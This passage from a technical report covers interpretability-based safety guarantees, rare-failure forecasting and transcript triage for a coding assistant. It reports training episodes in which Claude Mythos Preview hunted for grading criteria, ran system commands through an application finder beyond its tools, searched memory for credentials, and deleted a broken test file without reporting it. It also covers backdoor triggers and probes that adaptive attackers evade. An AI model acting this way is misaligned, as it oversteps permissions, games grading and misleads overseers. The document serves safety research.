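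1. Write a rule for which inputs belong to the domain, precise enough that an outsider could apply it without seeing the assistant's answer. Record what the ablations held constant, since the circuit doesn't explain that part.
2. Report the worst cases inside the domain as well as the average, and repeat the circuit search on resampled data. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.
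3. Change one thing at a time, such as the wording, the objects or the programming language, until the circuit stops accounting for the behaviour. These failures mark the edge of the domain better than a guess would.
4. Sample real requests, estimate the share outside the domain, and put it into the bound.
5. Decide what happens to outside inputs. The company can block them, send them to a person, or count them as failures.

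The company can monitor whether the circuit is active while the model is in use. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) measured whether the circuits that models use for sums written in digits were also active on sums written in words. When a model didn't use the circuit, it almost always got the answer wrong, but using the circuit didn't guarantee a right answer. Monitoring therefore gives the company good reason to distrust an output when the circuit is inactive, but only mild reassurance when it is active.

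Another sign is that the circuit, run alone, gives a different answer from the full model more often than it did in testing, which the company can check on a small random sample of live requests. If ablating the circuit no longer changes the answer, the model is probably computing it another way. A rise in the number of requests the gate blocks suggests that users are asking for different things. Because the circuit describes one set of weights, the company should repeat steps 2 and 3 after every update to the assistant, even if users' requests stay the same.

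## Bounding behaviour when part of the network is unexplained

On the 15 standard forms, the company's circuit accounts for nearly everything the assistant does. The company can guarantee how the assistant behaves on those forms without understanding the rest of the network. To do this, it must put an upper limit on how much the rest could contribute, and show that even the worst contribution within that limit would not change the outcome.

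### Margin and residue

Suppose the assistant has to choose between a secure encryption method and an outdated one. Let $s(x)$ be its score for the outdated method minus its score for the secure one on input $x$, so that it makes the unsafe choice when $s(x)$ is above zero. The company splits this score into the part its circuit explains, $g(x)$, and the residue, $r(x)$:

$$s(x) = g(x) + r(x)$$

If $g(x)$ is never above $-3.0$ on a standard form and $r(x)$ never adds more than 0.5, then $s(x)$ is at most $-2.5$ and the assistant never makes the unsafe choice on those forms. If the company can only show that $r(x)$ stays below 4.0, it can only conclude that $s(x)$ stays below 1.0. It then has no guarantee that the assistant avoids the unsafe choice, even if $r(x)$ has never exceeded 0.2 in tests.

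The split requires no assumptions, because the company can define $r$ as whatever $g$ leaves out. Finding a limit on $r$ that holds for every input is harder, but the architecture sometimes provides one. An attention head's output is a weighted average of vectors computed from the words so far, so it can't be longer than the longest of those vectors. If the unexplained heads together add a vector of length at most $L$, and the score is the dot product of the activations with a vector $w$, then the heads' direct contribution is at most $\|w\|L$. This limit is safe but very loose, because it covers the worst case, in which the heads' output points exactly in the unsafe direction. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, a vector pointing in a random direction would typically contribute about a sixtieth as much.

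Average reconstruction error doesn't limit how large the residue can be on a single input, because a huge residue on one input in a million barely changes the average. If the average residue is 0.1, at most one input in 30 can have a residue of 3.0 or more, since a larger share would push the average above 0.1. But an attacker can choose inputs from that group. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), which builds a guarantee from a sparse autoencoder, also defines the gap between the model and its imitation as an average, the expected difference in loss, so it doesn't limit the difference on any single input.

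### How errors grow through layers

Most of the residue doesn't go straight to the score. It passes through later layers, which can amplify it. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) follows the error from layer to layer. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ is the largest possible error entering layer $l$, $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs, and $\delta_l$ is the new error the explanation makes at that layer, then

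$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

The table shows the resulting limit when every layer adds a new error of 0.01.

| Most a layer can magnify a difference | Limit after 10 layers | Limit after 40 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 time | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1.1 times | 0.16 | 4.4 |
| 2 times | 10 | 11 billion |

A margin of 3.0 would be enough for 40 layers if each layer could magnify the error by a factor of at most 1, but not if the factor were 1.1. A transformer layer adds its result to its input, so the general limit on the factor is 1 plus the most that the added part can magnify a difference. This limit is always above 1 unless the added part does nothing. The real error may be far smaller, because errors often point in different directions and later layers may shrink them, but the company has to prove this before using it in a guarantee.

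### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested how much an explanation of a model helps in proving how well it performs, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 tiny transformers, from different random starting points, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the models got 99.92% of sequences right.

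The models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. Each number's position in the sequence has a small influence, as does a direct route that lets the final number affect the output without passing through the attention head.

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, each of which uses a model's weights to calculate a lower bound on its accuracy. They measured a proof's length by how much arithmetic it needs.

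1. The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences. It needs no understanding and gives the exact accuracy.
2. A much shorter one relies on the way attention averages what it copies. If the model is right on every simpler sequence made from the largest number, the final number and one other number in the original, it must also be right on the original. The researchers therefore only had to check sets of three numbers, assuming the worst order for each set.
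3. The shortest proofs avoid going through all sets of three. They treat numbers well below the largest as a group, assume the worst member of the group, and limit the direct route separately.

Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation", because it gives each unexplained component the value that does the most harm.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
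| Check sets of three numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs and assume the worst for the rest | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but with a cruder way of adding worst cases | About 2 million | 34.9% |
| Check pairs and simplify the direct route, with a careful limit on the error | About 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same, with a crude limit on the error | About 2 million | 0.0003% |

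Checking sets of three takes about four million times less arithmetic than running every sequence, and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. With even less arithmetic, the guarantee depends heavily on how the researchers handle what they have left out. The methods in the last two rows simplify the same models in the same way, but one guarantees 63% accuracy and the other practically nothing.

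Understanding how a model's parts are related can tighten a bound that adds up their worst cases. Suppose two parts contribute $y$ and $-y+z$, where $y$ lies between 0 and 10 and $z$ is 0 or 0.1. Their sum is $z$, so it can't fall below 0. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives 0 for the first and $-10$ for the second, for a lower bound of $-10$. This bound is too low because it lets $y$ be 0 in one part and 10 in the other. If researchers know that the second part depends mostly on $y$, they can move its average over $z$, which is $-y+0.05$, into the first part. The first part is then always 0.05, the second is never below $-0.05$, and the lower bound is exactly 0. In the table, this step accounts for the difference between 34.9% and 70.2%.

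Attempts to shorten the proofs further failed because of unexplained noise. The models' attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together, and one pattern in the product is about 620 times stronger than the next. Replacing the whole product with that pattern causes little error. To save more arithmetic, the researchers simplified the individual matrices before multiplying them. Each simplification caused a small error, but they had to assume that these errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit was orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

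The same problem arises when many small contributions are added together. A hundred errors of 0.01 can add up to 1.0 if they all point the same way, but typically total about 0.1 if their signs are random. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a network. If they are right, the obstacle will remain even when researchers understand every meaningful part of a model.

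A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% does not rule out failures. It leaves about 790,000 sequences without a guarantee, although the models get nearly all of them right. The proof identifies the sequences it covers, so a user who needed certainty could filter the model's inputs to accept only those.

### Larger models and automatic proofs

Researchers have since extended the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) proves how a layer that earlier work had left unexplained does clock arithmetic. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turns rival explanations of networks trained on group operations into proofs. The paper's new explanation gave stronger guarantees with shorter proofs, which is a more objective reason to prefer it than how complete it sounds. But in all these studies, people had to write the proof by hand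 for each kind of model.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes how to produce a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that represents several layers with a single set of units. The main model writes simple stories and has 33 million parameters, about 4,000 times as many as the models that pick the largest number. The method gives a meaningful limit for a single layer of neurons but not for the whole model, and it doesn't yet fully handle attention or normalisation.

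Much of the error arises because several dictionary features drive the same neuron, while the proof handles only the strongest one exactly. On average, the strongest feature supplied 30% of a neuron's total input from features. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, and to 92% with about 25% more reconstruction error. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron retained 63% of the full reconstruction's performance with a moderate penalty, compared with 10% without one. Developers may therefore be able to make an explanation easier to prove things about, though a stronger penalty halved the full reconstruction's performance in the same layer.

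In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a verification program to prove that a circuit's output never differs from the whole network's by more than a set amount, for any input in a small region around chosen images. The program compares the network with a copy that contains only the circuit, giving both the same input. The networks are small image classifiers of the kind used in verification competitions, and the circuits typically contain between 7 and 30 neurons or filters.

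Circuits that researchers had found by testing sample images passed this check only 9.5 to 46.5% of the time, depending on the dataset. When the search included the check at every step, every circuit passed, and the circuits were only slightly larger. These searches took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than half a second for sampling.

A circuit's score depends on what replaces the components outside it, so Hadad and colleagues also require the circuit to agree with the network for every set of values that those components could take on inputs in the region. Circuits chosen using zeros or averages as replacements met this requirement 33 to 63% of the time. This is strong evidence that ordinary circuit tests miss nearby failures, but the proofs apply only close to the chosen images. Slight changes in brightness define a natural small region around a picture, but a prompt has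 no obvious equivalent. Current verification tools also can't handle the largest models.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

When a worst-case bound is too loose to be useful, the company can estimate the probability of failure instead. Ordinary testing needs billions of tests to distinguish a failure rate of one in a billion from zero. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate such small probabilities with far fewer tests.

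The researchers used transformers with one, two and four layers and generated inputs by drawing each token independently from a fixed list, such as common words in Spanish text. For each of eight such lists, they picked output tokens that the model produced less than once in 100,000 inputs but more than once in a billion. They measured these rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

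Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distorted distribution $q$ in which the rare output is more common, then weight each success by how likely its input was under the real distribution $p$:

$$P(\text{rare output}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{rare output on } x\}\right]$$

Suppose an output occurs once in a million inputs. Ordinary sampling would probably not produce it in 65,000 tries. If the distorted distribution produces it once in 100 tries, with an average weight of 1/10,000, the researchers see about 650 examples in the same number of tries. Multiplying 1/100 by the average weight then gives the correct rate of one in a million.

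The other two methods don't require finding an input that produces the rare output. The better one splits the model's final activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part then turns 65,000 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the rare output's score and the top score.

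Importance sampling did best, followed by recombining activations. Fitting a bell curve was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. The comparison makes the methods look more accurate than they would be in real use, because Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates using the known rates of other rare tokens. A company estimating how often its assistant leaks a password would not have known rates to adjust with.

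The recombination method is still interesting because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an example of the behaviour. Wu and Hilton mention a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a code that is practically impossible to reverse. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate if one treats the codes as random. A backdoor's secret trigger is just as hard to find, but the independence assumption may fail there because the trigger might push both parts of the activation towards the unsafe output together. A sample without the trigger would not show this.

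The experiments also cover only single output tokens and inputs whose tokens are independent, a much simpler setting than an assistant writing a whole program. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with an adaptive search over activations, which avoids the problem that text changes only in whole tokens. The search may reach activations that no actual prompt produces.

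### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how bad the worst of many future prompts will be. A model that refuses a dangerous request may comply if someone sends the same request a thousand times. The researchers therefore measure the probability of the bad behaviour for each test prompt, not just whether it occurs in a single response.

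They found that the highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of prompts. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-\beta}$$

The method fits $C$ and $\beta$ to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The logarithm of the chance then shrinks in magnitude by a third when $n$ grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the worst of 100,000 prompts will have a chance of about 1.7%.

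In the main experiment, the prompts asked Claude models for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and the average error was about a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts did so 72% of the time.

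Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, because that is quick to compute. In a smaller test closer to real misuse, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues can also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all prompts. This chance may be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause one, because small chances add up over many prompts.

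The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which is no longer true when an attacker adapts to the model. In most experiments, the researchers checked forecasts only up to a few hundred times the size of the test, and never beyond 5,000 times, while popular models receive billions of requests. The method also extrapolates from the ten worst test prompts to even worse ones. This is reasonable if danger increases smoothly across prompts, but a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears.

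### Arguments from missing paths

Some guarantees require almost no knowledge of what a network has learned. For example, if no path carries a piece of information to a component, the component's output can't depend on that information, whatever its weights are.

The direct route in the models that pick the largest number is a valid example. It takes in only the final number and its position, so it can't compare that number with the other three. This follows from the architecture. A similar argument applies to any language model that reads from left to right. If the coding assistant writes a function before the customer's name appears in its context, the name can't have caused a security hole in that function. The assistant might still have recognised the customer from something earlier, such as an unusual programming library, so the argument rules out the name as a cause, but not the customer's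 identity.

The similar claim that the order of the numbers doesn't affect these small models' outputs does not hold. Removing the effect of position on attention left average accuracy essentially unchanged, and most position effects are small. But they aren't zero, so order could matter on a sequence where the model's top outputs are nearly tied. When the researchers checked sets of three numbers, they assumed the worst order and accepted a lower guarantee rather than claiming that order was irrelevant.

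A safety argument can also rely on a path that is missing from training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training a system to predict whether statements are true without ever rewarding it for what happens after people use its predictions. Training would then not directly favour predictors that manipulate people. Bengio and colleagues also assume that harmful manipulation requires coordinated errors across many questions, and that very few possible predictors make such errors. Under these and other assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

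The missing path removes one cause of dangerous behaviour, but the behaviour could still arise by accident, so the proof also needs dangerous predictors to be rare. Bengio and colleagues leave out deliberate misuse and harm caused by honest mistakes. They also describe what the system for preparing the training data must achieve, but haven't built that system. In practice, a company could easily reopen the path by keeping whichever version of a predictor users liked best, because this would select predictors for their effects on people.

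### Gradual and sudden failure

Whether a bound weakens gradually depends partly on how the company words its claim. Suppose the explained part's margins on the standard forms are spread evenly between 1 and 5. If the residue is at most 0.5, the company can guarantee that the assistant never makes the unsafe choice on these forms. If the limit on the residue rises to 2, the company can still guarantee this for 75% of the forms, and at 4, for 25%. But it can no longer guarantee this for every form once the limit passes 1.

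Bounds that pass through many layers become too loose to be useful much faster. If each layer can double an error, halving the error each layer introduces extends the proof by only one layer. A better dictionary would therefore help much less than a proof that errors don't build up.

Statistical estimates have a less visible weakness. A hidden backdoor might not change them at all, so a company could get the same reassuring forecast with or without one. An argument that relies on a missing path holds even if the rest of the network is entirely unexplained, but a single weak connection invalidates it. The company then has to treat that connection as part of the unexplained remainder and limit its effect.

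The company could also compute the explained part separately and limit the rest of the network to moving the score by at most 0.5 in either direction. The assistant could then never make the unsafe choice where the explained part favours the safe one by more than 0.5, whatever the rest of the network computes. This guarantee applies only to the altered assistant, which would lose any useful ability that needs a larger contribution from the unexplained part. Judging by how much GPT-4 lost when researchers replaced its activations with a dictionary's output, that loss could be severe if the company applied the limit to everything the assistant does. The loss would be much easier to accept if the limit applied only to a single choice between two encryption methods.

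## Using partial understanding to decide what to test

The company won't have a useful limit on the unexplained part of its network for most of what the assistant does. It can still use the features it understands to choose what to examine first. For example, it can rank the assistant's transcripts by the activity of a feature related to security holes. Reviewers then read the highest-ranked transcripts, run the code and decide whether anything is wrong. They confirm every finding through behaviour or their own judgement, so a mislabelled feature wastes their time but doesn't by itself produce a false claim.

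### How many bad transcripts triage finds

Suppose 20 of 100,000 transcripts contain a security hole and reviewers have time to read 1,000. If they choose at random, they find 0.2 bad transcripts on average, and 82% of the time they find none. If they instead read the 1,000 transcripts ranked highest by an internal signal, and those include 60% of the bad ones, they find 12. With a much weaker signal, where the top 1,000 include only 10% of the bad ones, they still find two.

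In general, if there are $B$ bad transcripts and the top share $t$ contains a share $c$ of them, then

$$\text{expected finds} = cB, \qquad \text{gain over random reading} = \frac{c}{t}$$

| Share of bad transcripts in the top 1% | Expected finds | Gain over random reading | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 60 times | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 2 | 10 times | 88% |
| 3% | 0.6 | 3 times | 46% |
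| 1% (no better than random) | 0.2 | None | 18% |

Triage suits a network that researchers only partly understand, because halving the signal's quality halves the number of bad transcripts that reviewers find, whereas a small rise in the residue can invalidate a guarantee. The last column assumes that the signal catches or misses each bad transcript independently. If all 20 bad transcripts come from one mechanism that the signal doesn't respond to, reviewers may find none.

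AUROC, the usual score for a classifier, is a poor guide to how well the classifier will work for triage. It is the chance that a random bad example ranks above a random good one. Suppose 20 transcripts are bad. A signal that spreads them evenly over the top 10% of the ranking has an AUROC of 0.95 but puts only two in the top 1%. Another signal could put 12 in the top 1%, scatter the rest at random, and have an AUROC of only 0.80.

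### Splitting the reading budget

After finding 12 bad transcripts, the company still doesn't know how many remain. There are about 20 in total if the signal captures 60% of bad transcripts, but about 120 if it captures 10%. The other 99% of transcripts could also contain a common fault that the signal misses completely.

To limit that possibility, the company can set aside part of the budget for transcripts drawn at random from those it doesn't otherwise read. If 100 random transcripts are all clean, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the bad share of the rest, which still allows about 2,900 bad transcripts. The table assumes that the top 900 transcripts contain 58% of the bad ones, the top 700 contain 55% and the top 500 contain 50%.

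| Flagged transcripts read | Random transcripts read | Expected finds among the flagged | Limit on the rest if the random ones are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 12 | None |
| 900 | 100 | 11.6 | 3%, or about 2,900 |
| 700 | 300 | 11 | 1%, or about 990 |
| 500 | 500 | 10 | 0.6%, or about 590 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.2 on average, from random reading | 0.3%, or about 300 |

No split brings the limit close to the true number. Ruling out 20 or more bad transcripts by random reading alone would require reading about 13,900 and finding none bad. The random reserve is there to catch common faults that the signal misses. If the company wants to catch a fault present in 1% of transcripts, it needs a reserve of about 300, and it can use the rest of the budget to read flagged transcripts in order of score. If a block of 100 flagged transcripts near the end contains no bad ones, the remaining hours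 are probably better spent on the reserve.

The company can estimate the signal's capture rate with little extra reading by scoring 60 transcripts from copies of the model with a planted fault and counting how many reach the threshold. If 36 do, the capture rate is probably between 47 and 72%. Finding 12 bad transcripts would then suggest a total of roughly 17 to 26, before allowing for chance variation in the number found. This estimate applies only to faults that affect the signal in the same way as the planted one.

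### Flagging transcripts from the training of Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic used this kind of triage on transcripts from the later stages of training Claude Mythos Preview, at a larger scale than it had before. According to the model's system card, researchers started with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). They used pairs of contrasting texts to find dictionary features for these concepts, and added other features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.

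They then periodically sampled transcripts, recorded the highest activation of the chosen features on each, and flagged transcripts in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The team discarded clusters in which a feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a deceptive character. People reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

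In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched the computer for files about how its task would be scored. The model eventually found the grading criteria. In another, the model couldn't finish a browser task with its tools, so it opened the application finder and used it to run system commands. Reviewers could confirm what happened in both cases by reading the model's actions, even if the feature labels were inaccurate.

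In a third episode, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left out the deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired as the model considered this workaround. The workaround was valid and might have looked harmless to someone checking only the result, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represented as moral ones.

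These episodes show that the method finds things worth reading. They don't give its capture rate, because Anthropic presents them as case studies and doesn't compare them with the results of reading the same number of random transcripts.

A top-1% threshold can also flag far more than 1% of transcripts. If a team set a separate threshold for each of 50 features, and the features fired independently, about 40% of transcripts would cross at least one. Scoring each transcript by its highest activation also makes long transcripts more likely to be flagged. If one token in a million crosses the threshold by chance, a 1,000-token transcript has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, while a 100,000-token transcript has a 9.5% chance.

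Finding very rare behaviour takes more than one stage of filtering. The *Claude Mythos Preview system card* reports that automated monitoring found clear cover-ups of wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor may have missed some. Suppose it is one in a million. Ten million transcripts would then contain about ten cover-ups, and the 1% ranked highest by the internal signal would be 100,000 transcripts, far too many for people to read. If that 1% included all ten cover-ups, and a language model narrowed it to 1,000 transcripts while keeping 80% of the genuine cases, reviewers would find eight.

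### Comparing a model before and after training

The company can also look for what changed when it trained a new version of the assistant, an approach called model diffing. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature this way. They could tell their misaligned models from their aligned ones just by how much the most relevant features' activity rose on a single prompt.

Vetter and colleagues found that only 7 to 27% of dictionary features changed activity at all after fine-tuning, and that a small fraction of features accounted for most of the change. This left about 30 candidates per model to test by steering. The choice of layer mattered, because features that changed in early layers mostly concerned the structure of the prompt, while those that changed in later layers mostly concerned the structure of the output. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation stood out most clearly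 in the middle layers.

A crosscoder can compare the two versions directly by learning one dictionary for both. Each unit has a direction in the base model, $d_i^{\text{base}}$, and another in the fine-tuned model, $d_i^{\text{ft}}$. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a standard way to classify units by the relative lengths of these directions:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{ft}}\|}$$

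A value near 1 means that the unit matters only in the base model, and a value near 0.5 means that both models share it. The company would look first at values near 0, which belong to the new version alone. Standard crosscoders are biased against finding these units because they are trained to reconstruct both models together, which favors units that help with both over units that help with only one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) tries to correct this by dividing the dictionary in advance, so that exclusive features don't compete with shared ones in the same way.

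The method has worked best on brief, narrow fine-tuning. When Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview before and after its much broader later training, researchers struggled to trace changes in behaviour to particular features. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training, so a rise in its activity didn't always mean the same thing. It also wasn't clear that the features whose activity changed most had the largest effects. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases or commands was enough to find examples that had reinforced the bad behaviour. A company should try that search first, since it needs no interpretability tools.

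### From flagged transcripts to new tests

A confirmed case of misbehaviour can become a repeatable test. Anthropic took transcripts in which Claude Mythos Preview had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action and had the model continue them many times. Running the same openings on the base model helped show what later training had changed. After that training, cheating on tasks and overstepping instructions were more common, while deception and destructive actions were modestly less common. The comparison is imperfect because the base model may have been responding to signs of misbehaviour in the openings.

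Internal signals can also suggest prompts for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the field's possible applications. In Claude Mythos Preview, directions representing positive emotions were more active before destructive actions than before similar moments when the model stopped to think. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" reduced deliberation and made destructive actions more common. Steering towards frustration or caution had the opposite effect.

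A tester at the coding-assistant company might therefore try long, friendly sessions in which everything goes well until the assistant meets an obstacle. Ordinary red-teaming, with its hostile users and obvious traps, could easily miss problems that arise in these sessions. The idea that such sessions cause problems is only a hypothesis, because steering changes activations directly and doesn't establish which conversations would produce the same state. But to test it, the tester only needs to run the sessions and check what the assistant does. Testers can similarly use evaluation-awareness signals to decide which scenarios to make more realistic.

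### Do cheaper signals work as well?

Dictionary features are expensive to produce, so a company should compare them with simpler signals. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open model. They expected a detector built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar prompts because it would not pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

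The training set had about 4,000 prompts, and the test set had 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that the detectors had not seen. Some test prompts contained harmful text but made a harmless request, such as repeating the text in capitals. A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single dictionary feature did worse than the probe even on the training data. Combinations of about 20 features fitted familiar data well but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

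The researchers then trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations. With the original dictionary, this lowered AUROC by about 0.002 on familiar data and 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts, so the reconstruction had probably lost relevant information. Small sets of features may also have performed poorly because "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of a few concepts. If so, a short list of readable features could fail even with a perfect dictionary.

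Dictionary features did help the team find faults in its data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected such differences before training the final probes, which probably made the linear probe look better too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a separate 2025 study, found that simple methods could uncover similar faults, and that adding sparse autoencoders to a set of ordinary probes didn't consistently improve detection.

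After these and other disappointing results, the DeepMind team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. In December 2025, its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out a broader change of direction. The team argues that researchers should judge interpretability by proxy tasks, measurable tasks chosen to track progress towards a real safety goal, and should try simple methods such as prompting and probing before developing complicated ones. It says it had spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction scores without learning what error was low enough to be useful. The team still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but it advises researchers who already know what they are looking for to build a dataset instead.

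Proxy tasks can mislead as well. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would pass a benchmark made of such thoughts but miss strategic deception. For triage, the natural proxy task is to count the confirmed faults that each signal finds in the same number of transcripts. The company should repeat the count with different kinds of fault, including some not used to develop the signals.

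In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained simple probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probe performed about as well as a language model asked to classify each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, because a probe reuses activations that Gemini has already computed. A system combining the two did better still, though with wide error bars. It used the probe's classification when the score was very high or very low and sent the uncertain 8% of cases to a language model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had similarly used probes as a first filter for language-model monitors.

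That arrangement differs from triage because the system has to decide every case, so the slower check is most useful where the probe's score is inconclusive. A team that can read only a few transcripts and wants to find the most faults should start with the highest scores. In both cases, the results depend on the probe's training data. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until Kramár and colleagues changed how the probes combined scores across tokens. The changes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the probe.

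For model diffing, a language model that reads the outputs is a strong competitor to a sparse autoencoder. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of describing how pairs of models differed in their answers to the same 1,000 user prompts. In one, a language model listed the differences between the answers and grouped them. The other ran the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder to find features that fired more often on one model's text. Neither method used the internals of the models being compared.

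The autoencoder and language-model methods were about equally accurate on 500 new prompts. Both detected that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful suggestions, though this applied to only 3.4% of the test cases. Only the language-model method found that the same model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The autoencoder method tended to describe details, such as the characters used to draw tables, while the language-model method described the use of tables.

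*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had reached a more favourable conclusion. It found bigger differences with the autoencoder than with two language-model methods, and at lower cost. But it compared how often a behaviour appeared in each model's answers, and Kempf and colleagues object that this kind of score mixes up how often a description applies with how reliably it picks the right model. A description that fits 5% of cases and always picks the right model gets the same score as one that fits every case and picks the right model 52.5% of the time. Kempf and colleagues also used an improved language-model method in their own comparison.

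Neither method discovered that one model had learned to assume its users were female. The assumption rarely showed in its responses to the test prompts, so the text contained almost no evidence of it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have exposed it. That possibility is the best reason for the company to pay for internal signals when a language model can already read every transcript.

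### Signs that triage is failing

Reviewers may start to treat unflagged transcripts as safe. If they skim the random reserve and miss half the faults in it, the limit it supports doubles. The company can mix flagged and random transcripts without telling reviewers which is which. It can also add a few transcripts with known faults to both groups to check whether reviewers are paying equal attention.

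Feature labels can also mislead. In one episode, Claude Mythos Preview searched a running program's memory for login credentials while an "unsafe and risky code" feature was active. Strengthening that feature made the model search less, often because it stopped and refused. Anthropic thinks such features represent both the forbidden action and the fact that it is bad, so high activation could mean that the model is about to break a rule or about to refuse. A team that counted all high activation as misbehaviour would penalise some refusals.

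A missing flag also doesn't mean that the concept is absent. In another episode, the model deleted a test file that its fix had broken and didn't mention this in its report. Text descriptions of its activations referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, but researchers found no dictionary feature for awareness of being graded. Anthropic suspects that its dictionary was too small to have learned one.

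Reading a transcript feature by feature is also slow, since even a short one can produce thousands of activations. Anthropic has tried averaging the activations over each conversational turn before applying the autoencoder. When a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9, the ordinary features were mostly about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A judging model rated the averaged features as the better description of a turn 77% of the time. But they were less useful for identifying the right turn out of ten, with a success rate of 74% compared with 95% for ordinary features, so a team that relied on them alone could miss specific evidence.

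Testers can look for a signal's weak points directly. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) had a language model search for inputs that fooled a probe for high-stakes conversations. The probe raised false alarms on legal boilerplate about cheap purchases and missed dry, procedural descriptions of high-stakes administrative work. The coding-assistant company should check whether its own signal misses holes in sessions that look just as routine.

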